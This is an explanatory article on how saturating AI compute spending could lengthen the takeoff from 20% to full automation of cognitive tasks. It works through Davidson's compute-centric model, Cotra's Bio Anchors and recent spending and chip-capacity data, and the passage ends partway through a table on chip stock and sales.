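# How saturating AI spending slows the growth of effective compute, and what that does to takeoff speed

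## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

In forecasts about artificial intelligence, "takeoff" is the period between AI that can do a modest part of human work and AI that can do all of it, or far more. Forecasters disagree about how long it will last. Governments, companies and researchers would have much more time to notice and respond to problems if it took a decade than if it took a few months. One influential way of estimating the length assumes that developers get more capable systems by spending more on computer chips, buying better chips, and finding training methods that get more out of each chip.

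Spending on computing power for AI is growing several-fold a year. This cannot last, because revenue, the size of the economy and the supply of chips all limit spending. If AI that can do all cognitive work needs only modest computing power, developers reach it while spending is still growing fast, and the transition from partial to full automation is quick. If it needs far more, they begin that transition after spending growth has slowed, so it takes longer.

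### Compute, and compute adjusted for better algorithms

Training an AI model takes a vast number of simple arithmetic steps called floating-point operations, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Numbers this large are easier to express in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. Growth of 0.5 OOM a year is about 3.2x, since two such years make a factor of ten, and growth of 0.3 OOM a year is about a doubling.

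Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations, and effective compute includes this progress, while a count of operations does not. The term is central to Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, which is the main source of the argument. In Davidson's example, one operation with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten with 2020 software, so a training run of 10^25 operations in 2025 would count as 10^26 in 2020 units.

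This convention rests on Davidson's assumption that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AI capable of all cognitive tasks with the ideas of 2020, given a few years for experts to experiment with the hardware and design the run. Later ideas only reduce the compute required. A discovery that changes what kind of system people build, and not just how much compute it takes, does not fit naturally on this scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, made roughly this objection to the earlier forecast on which Davidson built. The Astral Codex Ten retrospective answers that no such break had occurred by 2026 and that progress had stayed smooth enough to measure. That is decent support for using the scale up to now, but weaker support for using it all the way to full automation.

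With the assumption granted, effective compute is a product of three factors:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Dollars times FLOP per dollar gives the number of operations, and algorithmic efficiency converts these into 2020 units. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rates of the three factors add:

growth of effective compute = growth of algorithmic efficiency + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of dollars spent

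Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give rounded figures for the preceding decade and for the period in which AI goes from doing a fifth of cognitive tasks to doing all of them.

| Source of growth | Preceding decade, OOMs a year | The same as a yearly multiple | Davidson's guess for the crossing, OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| More spending | 0.5 | 3.2x | 0.3 |
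| Cheaper compute | 0.1 | 1.3x | 0.2 |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 2.5x | 0.8 |
| Effective compute | 1.0 | 10x | 1.3 |

Total growth is the sum of the OOMs or, equivalently, the product of the multiples. Percentage increases can't be combined in either way. For example, yearly increases of 216%, 26% and 151% sum to 393%, but the true total increase is 900%.

Spending accounted for half of the growth in effective compute over the preceding decade. If spending had stayed flat and the other two factors had grown as they did, effective compute would have grown by 0.5 OOM a year instead of 1. As the last column shows, Davidson expected total growth to rise even as spending growth fell, because he expected AI to speed up research on chips and algorithms. The claim is that slower spending growth makes the crossing slower than it would otherwise have been, though progress could still be faster than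 today's.

More recent data don't change the proportions much. According to the retrospective, John Crox checked Davidson's model in 2025 and found that effective compute had been growing about 10.7x a year, from 3.6x more compute and algorithms 3.0x as efficient. That is again about 1 OOM a year, with a little over half from compute, and it is far above the 3.6x total that the forecasts of 2020 and 2023 had assumed. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which the forecasters had assumed would be about 30% a year and which was measured at about 200%. (Davidson had called his own assumption conservative.) The more of the growth that comes from algorithms, the less a spending slowdown reduces it, unless algorithmic progress slows too.

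### Full automation and the gap before it

Davidson measures AI capability by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could take over. He defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This covers nearly all office work and much else. A plumber, for example, does cognitive tasks when looking at a leak, listening to the pipes and deciding what to do, but not when turning the wrench. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020, so "20% of tasks" means a fifth of the value of cognitive work rather than a fifth of all occupations.

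In his usage, AI can "readily" do a task if it would be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and rearrange their workflows so that AI could do it, and if they could finish those changes within one year by making them a priority. They need not have made the changes. The definition therefore tracks what AI is capable of, but excludes tasks that would need a decade of custom engineering.

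One copy of a system is enough to show that AI can perform a task, but automating the task takes enough copies to replace everyone who does it now. Full automation means that AI could readily do all cognitive tasks and that people could run enough copies to replace the human workers doing them. In Davidson's simulations, the distinction between performing and automating tasks mostly shifts the results by less than a year, because a world with enough chips to train such a system usually has enough to run it at scale.

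The compute requirement is the effective compute needed to train AI capable of full automation. It is uncertain by several OOMs. Davidson's central guess was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, but he also ran his model with a central value of 10^31. Developers can often make up for a smaller training run by letting the finished model work longer on each problem, and Davidson thought this might reduce the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs.

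The automation gap is how much more effective compute AI needs to do 100% of cognitive tasks than to do 20% of them. Davidson calls it the effective FLOP gap. His best guess was 4 OOMs, so that if full automation takes 10^36 FLOP, AI that can do a fifth of the tasks takes 10^32. He regarded anything from 1 to 8 OOMs as plausible, and the evidence does pull in different directions:

- GPT-3 took about 300 times the compute of its predecessor GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which makes about 5 OOMs.
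- Among humans, a 10% larger brain goes with roughly 5 extra IQ points. Stretched to a brain ten times larger (Davidson himself called the extrapolation heroic), this suggests a gap of about 2 OOMs.
- Automating a fifth of a job is awkward, because its tasks are entangled with one another. AI able to do so without a long reorganisation may already be close to doing the whole job, and that narrows the gap.
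- Some tasks may call for training on projects that last months, where a few seconds of work per example suffice for others. The gap could then exceed 5 OOMs.

Brain comparisons treat intelligence as a single scale, but AI is very uneven and can be superhuman at one task and hopeless at the next. That unevenness suggests a wider gap, since AI could do the tasks that suit it long before it could do the rest. None of this evidence comes close to establishing how wide the gap is.

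Takeoff time is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%, so a faster takeoff means a shorter takeoff time. Davidson concedes that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. One or two isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, might be enough to reach 5%, while by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy, and the measure would miss much of what people want to time. The 20% threshold also corresponds to a recognisable sum of about $10 trillion a year, because world output was about $100 trillion a year when he wrote and about half of that went to pay for labour.

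He considered timing takeoff by economic growth instead, for example by how long growth takes to rise from 5% a year to 30%. Growth is much easier to observe than the share of tasks that AI could in principle do. But AI capabilities might leap ahead while bottlenecks held the economy back, and a measure based on growth would then register takeoff late. He admits that the task measure is also flawed, because the economy has no fixed list of tasks and AI will help to create new ones.

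Two other intervals have similar names. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized "takeoff" as the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, which begins about where Davidson's interval ends. Davidson guessed that it would last less than a year, mainly because AI systems could by then multiply the research effort on algorithms more than tenfold. If he is right, spending that levels off over several years would have little effect on it. The other interval is the time that businesses and governments take to put AI to use, which Davidson calls impact takeoff in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the report. He guesses that, if AI does what its makers intend, its actual use would take about ten years to spread from a fifth of tasks to nearly all of them, well behind the growth in capability.

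### Where the argument comes from

The framework goes back to Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. Her draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors, asked how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI" and when a developer could afford that much. She estimated the requirement from biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs, and spread her probability across several of them. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, she assigned a 10% probability to all of the comparisons being much too low. To estimate when a developer could afford the compute, she projected algorithmic progress, chip prices and willingness to spend. In her projection, spending on the largest training run grew quickly at first, then by only about 3% a year once it reached roughly $200 billion.

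The two ingredients of the claim, an uncertain compute requirement and spending that rises steeply before nearly levelling off, were in place in 2020. Cotra wanted to estimate a date, however, so she did not need to ask how quickly the final stretch would pass. Davidson did ask that, and he added the 20% milestone, let partly capable AI speed up research, and let spending grow for longer before reaching a cap. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes his model and a later one, GATE, as descendants of Bio Anchors, since both took its method for estimating the compute requirement and then modelled the automation of AI research.

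Davidson credits Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on the economics of advanced AI, with introducing many of the core ideas. Davidson writes in his post that "The easier AGI is to develop, the faster takeoff will be". He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks. His report explains that one quick way to enlarge the biggest training run is to give it a larger fraction of the world's AI chips. If AGI is easy to develop, that fraction is still small when AI reaches the 20% mark, so developers can raise it a lot during the crossing, whereas if AGI is hard, they have already made most of the possible increase by then. The claim about spending is broader because total world spending on AI chips can also level off, but the reasoning is the same.

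### Arrival, width and speed

Discussions of takeoff tend to conflate the date of full automation, the width of the automation gap, and the speed at which developers cross it. The date depends on the whole distance from today's models to the compute requirement. The width is measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) and the speed in OOMs per year, so dividing the width by the speed gives roughly the takeoff time.

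A low compute requirement for full automation brings its date forward. It also limits the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them, because today's AI falls short of 20% and the gap has to fit between today's models and full automation. This is why people merge the requirement, the date and the gap, but the three don't always change together. If the requirement stays fixed and the gap is wider, AI that can do 20% of tasks comes sooner and starts helping with research sooner, so full automation arrives earlier even though takeoff lasts longer. When Davidson narrowed the gap in his model and held the requirement fixed, takeoff became two years shorter but full automation came three years later.

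The claim about spending concerns how fast developers cross the gap in effective compute. A test of it should hold the gap's width fixed and check whether the same number of OOMs takes longer to cross when developers reach it later. A model in which easy targets go with fast takeoffs does not by itself confirm the claim, because narrower gaps explain some of that pattern.

The effect on takeoff speed depends on whether developers enter the gap before or after spending growth slows. A high requirement does not by itself put the gap after the slowdown. Algorithms that become three times as efficient every year add almost 5 OOMs of effective compute in a decade without any increase in spending, so developers could reach even a distant target while budgets are still growing.

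## Why would slower spending growth lengthen takeoff?

The argument compares two cases. AI spending follows the same path in both, and the automation gap is equally wide, but full automation takes more effective compute in one than in the other. Five premises lead to the conclusion that takeoff lasts longer where the requirement is higher:

1. Takeoff time is the width of the automation gap divided by the average speed at which developers cross it.
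2. That speed is the sum of three growth rates: spending on the largest training run, FLOP per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency.
3. Spending on the largest run can't keep growing at its present rate, so its growth will slow at some point.
4. When it slows, the other two growth rates don't rise enough to make up for it.
5. A higher compute requirement puts more of the crossing after the slowdown.

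Premise 1 is simple division, but it assumes that AI capability rises smoothly with effective compute. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson gave about a 6% chance to a large jump around the human range, meaning a single step worth more than ten years of earlier progress. Such a jump could take AI across even a wide gap very quickly, however slowly spending was growing. The premise also leaves out training data. If good data are slow to collect, they could limit how fast AI improves, and extra chips would help less.

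Premise 2 follows from defining effective compute as a product, but the three growth rates may still affect one another. If researchers need ever more compute to find better algorithms, slower spending growth also slows algorithmic progress, and takeoff lengthens by more than it would from the spending term alone.

The case for premise 3 is strong, but the limits on chips and money don't show when spending growth will slow. The argument holds only if the slowdown comes early enough to lengthen takeoff.

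Premise 4 is easier to doubt, because in Davidson's simulations AI's help with research makes the crossing about 2.5 times as fast. But an early crossing gets the same kind of help, so this objection works only if a late crossing gets enough extra help to replace the lost spending growth.

Premise 5 depends on what drives spending. If today's revenue and factories set the pace of spending growth, the slowdown comes at roughly the same date however hard full automation is, so AI reaches full automation after the slowdown if it is hard enough. If investors respond mainly to what AI can do, spending might surge as AI approaches full automation, even if that happens late.

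Whether a more gradual takeoff brings AGI sooner also depends on what the comparison holds fixed. The forum post *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* argues, in line with Davidson's results, that it does when the requirement for AGI is held fixed. A commenter showed that a more gradual takeoff can bring AGI later if the gradual and sudden takeoffs instead reach AI half as difficult as AGI in the same year.

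Scenarios for fast and slow takeoff usually change both the gap and the speed. In the slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson's aggressive case crosses a gap of 1 OOM at 2 OOMs a year, which takes half a year. His conservative case crosses a gap of 8 OOMs at 0.5 OOMs a year, which takes 16 years. The second takeoff is 32 times as long because the gap is eight times as wide and the speed is a quarter as high. Slower spending growth is only one possible cause of the lower speed.

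### Three stages of spending growth

Spending on the largest training run equals world spending on AI chips multiplied by the share of those chips that the run uses. These two have different limits, so growth in spending on the run is likely to slow in steps.

In the rising-share stage, compute for the largest developers and training runs grows faster than the world's supply of AI chips because they use a growing share of it. The industry-growth stage begins when that share stops rising, after which frontier compute grows only as fast as world AI compute. In the saturated stage, AI spending grows no faster than the economy, so compute grows mainly through better chips.

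*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25x a year through 2027 and that the leading company's share of it would grow 1.5x a year. Together, these rates mean the company's compute would grow about 3.4x (0.53 OOMs) a year. If its share stopped rising and nothing else changed, its compute would grow 2.25x (0.35 OOMs) a year.

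Dean also expected a shortage of silicon wafers to cut growth in chip production from 1.65x a year to around 1.25x after 2027. His figures cover all the chips the company uses. He expected the company to shift many of them from training to automated research, in which case its largest training run would grow more slowly than its total compute.

Frontier developers did not use most of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so their share still had room to rise.

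Cotra's 2020 forecast, in which spending growth eventually drops to 3% a year, is the simplest illustration of the saturated stage. Until the drop, spending on the largest run, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double about every two and a half years. Davidson calculates in his full *Takeoff speeds report* that effective compute grows by 0.36 OOMs a year before the drop and 0.26 after it. A gap of 4 OOMs therefore takes 11 years to cross at the faster rate and 15 at the slower one. The extra four years come entirely from slower spending growth. The effect is fairly modest here because spending supplied only a third of the growth before the drop.

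### Davidson's toy model

Davidson expected spending to grow faster than Cotra expected, and he split it into a world total and a share of that total. His toy model leaves out AI automation. It estimates how long takeoff would last if developers demonstrated their systems but nobody used them, so that all progress came from human effort and investment.

He states growth as continuous rates. A quantity growing at a continuous rate of 72% a year becomes e^0.72, or about 2.05, times as large after a year. Unlike ordinary yearly percentages, continuous rates can be added, and dividing them by 2.303 (the natural logarithm of 10) converts them to OOMs a year.

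| Source of growth | Continuous yearly rate | Yearly multiple | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world chips in the largest run | 72% | 2.05x | 0.31 |
| World spending on chips | 22% | 1.25x | 0.10 |
| FLOP per dollar | 23% | 1.26x | 0.10 |
| Algorithmic efficiency ("software") | 31% | 1.36x | 0.13 |
| Total while the share is rising | 148% | 4.4x | 0.64 |
| Total after the share stops rising | 76% | 2.1x | 0.33 |

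All four rates are guesses about the period after investors and governments "wake up" to what advanced AI is worth. For world spending on chips, Davidson looked at chipmakers' recent revenue, the time it takes to build a factory, and how fast countries have expanded munitions production in wartime. For software, he assumed that cumulative spending on research grows at 25% a year and that each doubling of this spending brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency. The rise in the share accounts for almost half of the growth in effective compute, so that growth slows by about half once the share reaches its limit.

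Effective compute would grow even more slowly once spending saturated. Davidson capped spending on the largest run at about 1% of world output, which he assumed would grow at 3% a year without automation. Replacing the 22% in the table with 3% gives a total of 57%, or 0.25 OOMs a year. The cap rarely mattered in his simulations because AI usually reached full automation before spending reached the cap.

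Davidson rounds both totals up generously, to 0.7 and 0.4. The first may be high because his text describes the share as growing about threefold a year. That would be a continuous rate of 110% rather than 72%, and would make the total 0.81.

The second may reflect faster progress in hardware over time. In his model, each doubling of total past spending on hardware research leads to roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar. When annual research budgets start growing faster, that total responds slowly, taking about eight years to grow by more than 10% a year. FLOP per dollar would then be growing at about 50% a year instead of 23%, and the speed without any rise in the share would be 0.45 OOMs a year. An average of 0.4 over a long crossing is therefore reasonable.

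To estimate takeoff time, Davidson supposes that the gap is 4 OOMs and that a rising share can supply 1 of them. Growth at 0.4 OOMs a year has to supply the other 3, which takes 7.5 years, and he rounds this to about 8. The average speed across the whole gap is then about 0.5 OOMs a year. At the unrounded speed of 0.33 OOMs a year, the 3 OOMs would take 9 years.

If the gap is only 2 OOMs, the rising share covers 1 OOM, and he says the remaining 1 OOM takes 2–3 years. A 4-OOM gap takes about three times as long to cross, because the same rise in the share still covers only 1 OOM and leaves 3.

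Both estimates subtract the share's contribution from the gap and allow no time for it. This works if the share reaches its limit before the gap is crossed, because the share rises alongside the other kinds of growth. But at 0.31 OOMs a year, raising the share tenfold takes 3.2 years, so a gap of 2 OOMs is about the narrowest for which the shortcut works. For narrower gaps, it gives times that are too short.

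### A formula for the crossing time

The following formula avoids that problem. It is new here and not Davidson's, although it uses his assumptions. Let G be the width of the gap in OOMs, and let v be the background speed, which is the growth of effective compute from everything except the rising share. Let r be the extra speed that the rising share adds, and let h be the headroom that the share has left when the crossing begins. After t years,

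progress in OOMs = v × t + the smaller of (r × t) and h

because the share adds r OOMs a year until it has added h, and then adds nothing more. Developers finish crossing when progress equals G, which gives

crossing time = the larger of G / (v + r) and (G − h) / v

The first expression is the time needed if the share rises throughout, which is the minimum for any crossing. The second is the time background growth needs to cover whatever the share can't supply. Both requirements must be met, so the crossing takes the longer of the two times.

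If G = 4, v = 0.4 and r = 0.31, with headroom of 1 OOM, the share reaches its limit after 3.2 years, by which time developers have crossed 2.3 OOMs. The remaining 1.7 OOMs take another 4.3 years at 0.4 OOMs a year, for a total of 7.5 years. Developers cross more than half of the gap in the first 43% of the time. Without help from automation, then, progress would be slowest in the years just before full automation.

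| Headroom when the crossing begins | Years to cross 4 OOMs | Years to cross 2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 OOMs | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 OOMs | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| 1 OOM | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 OOMs | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| 2 OOMs | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 OOMs | 5.6 | 2.8 |

Each column holds the gap fixed, so reading down it isolates the effect of speed.

Each OOM of headroom saves up to 1/v years, the time background growth would have taken to supply that OOM. With v at 0.4 OOMs per year, that is 2.5 years. Extra headroom stops saving time once the share is rising throughout the crossing. For a gap of 4 OOMs, this happens at a headroom of 1.75 OOMs, which is how much the share can add in the 5.6 years the crossing takes at full speed. Any further headroom is still unused when AI reaches full automation, so the first OOM saves 2.5 years but the second saves only 1.9.

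The formula also limits how much longer a crossing can take. A crossing during which the share doesn't rise takes (v + r)/v times as long as one during which it rises throughout. With these numbers, that is 1.8 times as long, however wide the gap is. If algorithms improve faster than Davidson assumed, v is larger and the ratio is closer to one. Davidson's value for r looks about right on later data. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at 0.7 OOMs a year and growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips at 0.4. The difference of 0.3 is a rough measure of how fast the largest runs have been increasing their share. It is rough because developers can also use more compute by training for longer.

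### What a higher requirement does to headroom

Headroom has been an input so far, but it depends on the compute requirement, the subject of the original claim. Suppose full automation takes 1 OOM more compute than expected and the gap is still 4 OOMs wide. Developers then need another OOM before they can begin the crossing. If the share is still rising, gaining that OOM takes 1.4 years and uses up 0.44 OOMs of the share's headroom. Each OOM of lost headroom adds 2.5 years to the crossing, so the crossing takes 1.1 years longer.

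A higher requirement lengthens the crossing only if the slowdown comes during it. If the requirement is low enough, developers reach full automation before the share hits its limit, and the crossing takes 5.6 years. Above the lowest requirement at which the slowdown affects the crossing, each extra OOM adds 1.1 years, up to a total of 4.4 years at 4 OOMs. If the requirement is at least that high, developers start the crossing after the share has stopped rising, and it takes 10 years.

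Davidson's two central requirements, 10^31 and 10^36 FLOP, are 5 OOMs apart. With a fixed gap, moving from the lower requirement to the higher one could lengthen takeoff by between 0 and 4.4 years, depending on how much effective compute developers have when the share stops rising.

### When a later crossing is no slower

The argument fails when the slowdown doesn't separate the two cases. In the example, both crossings take 5.6 years if developers would finish them before the slowdown, and 10 years if both begin after it. Either way, the one with the higher requirement happens later but takes no longer. So a higher requirement doesn't always mean a slower takeoff, even with the gap held fixed. Someone who thinks full automation is very far off can't use the end of the rising share to argue that takeoff would be even slower if full automation were further off. They would need another slowdown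 between the two cases, such as the start of the saturated stage.

Faster hardware progress can weaken the argument but doesn't overturn it. Suppose that research budgets for chips have been growing quickly for eight years before a late crossing begins, raising the background speed to 0.45 OOMs a year. With no room left for spending to grow, a gap of 4 OOMs then takes 8.9 years to cross, compared with 12.1 years at the original unrounded speed of 0.33. An early crossing at 0.64 takes 6.2 years, so the late crossing is still slower, but by 2.7 years instead of 5.9. This offset disappears if chip research budgets start growing quickly only when AI nears the gap, because hardware progress won't have sped up before the late crossing begins.

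A late surge in spending could weaken the argument more. Davidson's slides allow for spending to grow faster or slower during the crossing, and in his full model the surge, or "wake up", happens when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, rather than on a set date. In the formula, a one-off increase in spending has the same effect as headroom if developers can complete it during the crossing at the same speed r. If governments or investors raised the budget of the largest run tenfold partway through a late crossing, they would shorten the crossing from 10 years to 7.5. An increase that added 0.31 OOMs a year throughout the crossing would shorten it to 5.6 years, the same as an early crossing, and a faster increase could make the late crossing shorter than the early one.

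The size of a late surge in spending depends on how much money is left to spend and whether factories can turn it into chips. Another commenter on the forum post about gradual takeoff argued that useful early systems don't bring AGI closer by attracting investment if investment is already saturated, meaning that developers couldn't make effective use of more resources. Full saturation would also rule out a late surge, because spending would have stopped growing before the crossing began and impressive AI couldn't restart that growth.

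## How fast is spending on AI compute growing?

Estimates of how fast AI compute is growing run from about 1.7x a year to about 5x, mainly because they count different things.

| Measure | What it counts | Yearly growth | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute | Operations in the largest training runs | 4–5x | 0.6–0.7 |
| Anthropic's compute bill | Dollars for all its computing, 2023 to 2026 | 4x | 0.6 |
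| Largest single data centre | Computing power at one site, since August 2024 | 3.3x | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's compute bill | Dollars for all its computing | 3x | 0.5 |
| AI chip sales | Computing power of each quarter's new chips, since 2024 | 2.5x | 0.4 |
| Capital expenditure of four large cloud companies | Dollars for buildings and equipment, 2024 to 2026 | 1.7x | 0.2 |

Single runs, sites and developers have grown faster than the industry as a whole, as expected in the rising-share stage. Dollar measures tend to grow more slowly than measures of computing power, because a dollar buys more computing each year. The rows cover different periods, so small differences between them mean little.

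### The largest training runs

Epoch AI's figure of 4–5x a year is for the number of operations in a run. Epoch AI estimates that FLOP per dollar rises about 1.35x a year, so the cost of a run grows more slowly, at 3.0–3.7x a year.

Hardware prices point to a similar rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, the most expensive cluster in June 2022 cost $200 million and the one in June 2025 used over $7 billion of hardware, a rise of about 3.3x a year. The comparison is loose because the 2022 machine belonged to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, while the 2025 machine, Colossus, belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). Owners also use a cluster for many runs, so it costs much more than any single run.

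These figures describe older models much better than current ones. The leading developers have disclosed very little about the training compute of their closed models since 2025, so outsiders have to estimate it from the size of data centres and the likely length of runs. Even Epoch AI's longer-term trend in run length rests on only 38 models released after 2020. If developers have moved chips from their largest runs into experiments, as Dean expected, growth in training compute could have slowed without outsiders knowing.

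### More chips, better chips and longer runs

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, using better chips, or running them for longer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or about 2.5x a year. The number of chips in them grew 1.6x a year, according to *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a summary of the research in the newsletter Superintelligence. This implies that performance per chip grew a little under 1.6x a year (2.5 / 1.6). Epoch AI estimates that the length of training runs has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 1.3x to 1.5x).

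| Source of growth in training compute | Yearly multiple | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.6x | 0.20 |
| Better chips | 1.6x | 0.19 |
| Longer runs | 1.4x | 0.15 |
| All three | 3.5x | 0.54 |

The product falls short of 4–5x. One likely reason is that the supercomputer data stop in early 2025, and the largest sites have grown faster since. Replacing 2.5x with the 3.3x growth of the largest data centre gives 4.6x a year. Developers can also train one model across several sites, which the size of a single cluster doesn't capture.

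The contribution of longer training runs is also uncertain. Epoch AI credits them with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but if they add 0.15 OOMs a year, they account for only a little over a fifth of the total growth of 0.6–0.7 OOMs a year. Either share matters for the slowdown, because developers can't keep lengthening runs indefinitely.

Higher chip prices offset part of the gain in performance. Performance per chip rose nearly 1.6x a year while FLOP per dollar rose 1.35x, so the price of a chip must have risen by roughly 15% a year. Cheaper computing therefore accounts for about 0.13 of the 0.54 OOMs in the table, and higher spending for about 0.41. Davidson's rounded figures for the preceding decade were 0.1 and 0.5.

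### What developers pay for compute

A developer's compute bill covers training, experiments and running finished models for customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its bills in October 2026 when it filed to go public. Before that, outsiders relied mostly on leaks to the press. The leaks were fairly accurate. Epoch AI had used them to estimate that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, and the actual figure was $7.33 billion.

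| Period | Anthropic's compute bill | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | |
| 2024 | about $2.4 billion | 5.6x |
| 2025 | $7.33 billion | 3.0x |
| First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | 3.8x on the first half of 2025 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion | about 4x the average quarter in the second half of 2025 |

The first and last figures come from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which puts the trend at 4x a year. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives the 2025 bill and says it was three times the 2024 bill, which implies the 2024 figure. The half-year bill is from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Growth dipped in 2025 and then recovered, and Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half of the year.

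Most of the increase has come from training, research and internal use. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on these in the first half of 2026, up from $1.20 billion a year earlier. That is almost 5x, while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3x. The largest training run may have grown at a different rate, because the category also includes experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The company runs its chips as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides what goes to training, research and customers.

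OpenAI spends more on compute than Anthropic, and its spending has grown by about 3x a year. Its figures are less certain than Anthropic's because its filing for a share sale is confidential. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which would continue the trend.

Spending on compute can grow faster than the amount of compute it buys. For example, when demand exceeds the capacity Anthropic has under contract, the company buys more at short notice, typically at a higher price per unit.

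### Capital expenditure

Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and servers. Much of the industry's capex comes from four "hyperscalers", companies that run very large cloud data centres: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion for the four in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That quarter's capex also equalled 84% of their total for 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. The Financial Times put their 2025 capex at about $410 billion, and the companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. Their capex therefore grew about 1.6x in 2025 and is on course to grow about 1.8x in 2026.

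| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Most indications of spending in 2027 are still vague. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has announced that the company will spend considerably more than this year's $220 billion, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht*, a German survey for investors. *微軟資本支出低於預期*, a news report from Taiwan's UDN, puts Alphabet's spending at over $300 billion, but Alphabet's finance chief, as quoted there, promised only a large increase, with details to follow in the next earnings call.

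Bank of America estimates that hyperscaler capex will be up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. If that covers the same four companies, their capex would grow by up to 1.6x that year, which is somewhat slower than in 2026 but a larger increase in dollars. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects over $1 trillion by extending the trend since early 2023, with hyperscaler capex having quadrupled in about three years.

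The four companies' capex is an imperfect measure of spending on AI compute because it includes Amazon's warehouses and leaves out other large buyers. The German survey lists about $243 billion of planned investment by Oracle, SpaceX, CoreWeave and Nebius, although Oracle's figure covers a financial year that ends in May 2027.

Spending on computing hardware can also grow faster than total capex when companies shift more of their capex to it. UDN reports that Microsoft's capex was about 30% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, while the share going to shorter-lived assets, mainly processors, rose from 50% to about 75%. Its spending on those assets therefore nearly doubled.

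### Physical computing power

Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents because chips differ so much in performance that a simple count is a poor measure. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an H100, the Nvidia chip used for much of the 2023 expansion.

They grew about 6x in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* describes an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3x a year. That estimate came from fitting a single trend from 2022 onward, so it averaged the surge with the slower growth that followed. The estimate of 2.5x is the better guide to late 2026.

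The largest single data centre has grown faster than chip sales. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Meta's Prometheus site held it in May 2026 with 760,000. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for electrical power at one site doubled only every ten months, or grew 2.3x a year. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 suggests that computing power per watt improved by about 1.4x a year and that the rest of the growth came from sites drawing more power.

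### Why sales, stock and spending grow at different rates

Chip sales add to the installed stock, which is all the chips in use. Developers train on this stock, so its growth matters more for training compute than sales growth. The stock and sales grow at the same rate only if sales have been growing at a steady rate for a long time.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Suppose the total is exactly 15 million, chipmakers sold 9 million of those in the latest year, and no chips wear out. Suppose also that sales grow 2.5x for one more year and then stop growing, while FLOP per dollar keeps rising 1.35x a year.

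| Year | Sales, millions | Stock at year's end, millions | Growth of the stock | Spending (year 0 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 15 | | 100 |
| 1 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 2.5x | 185 |
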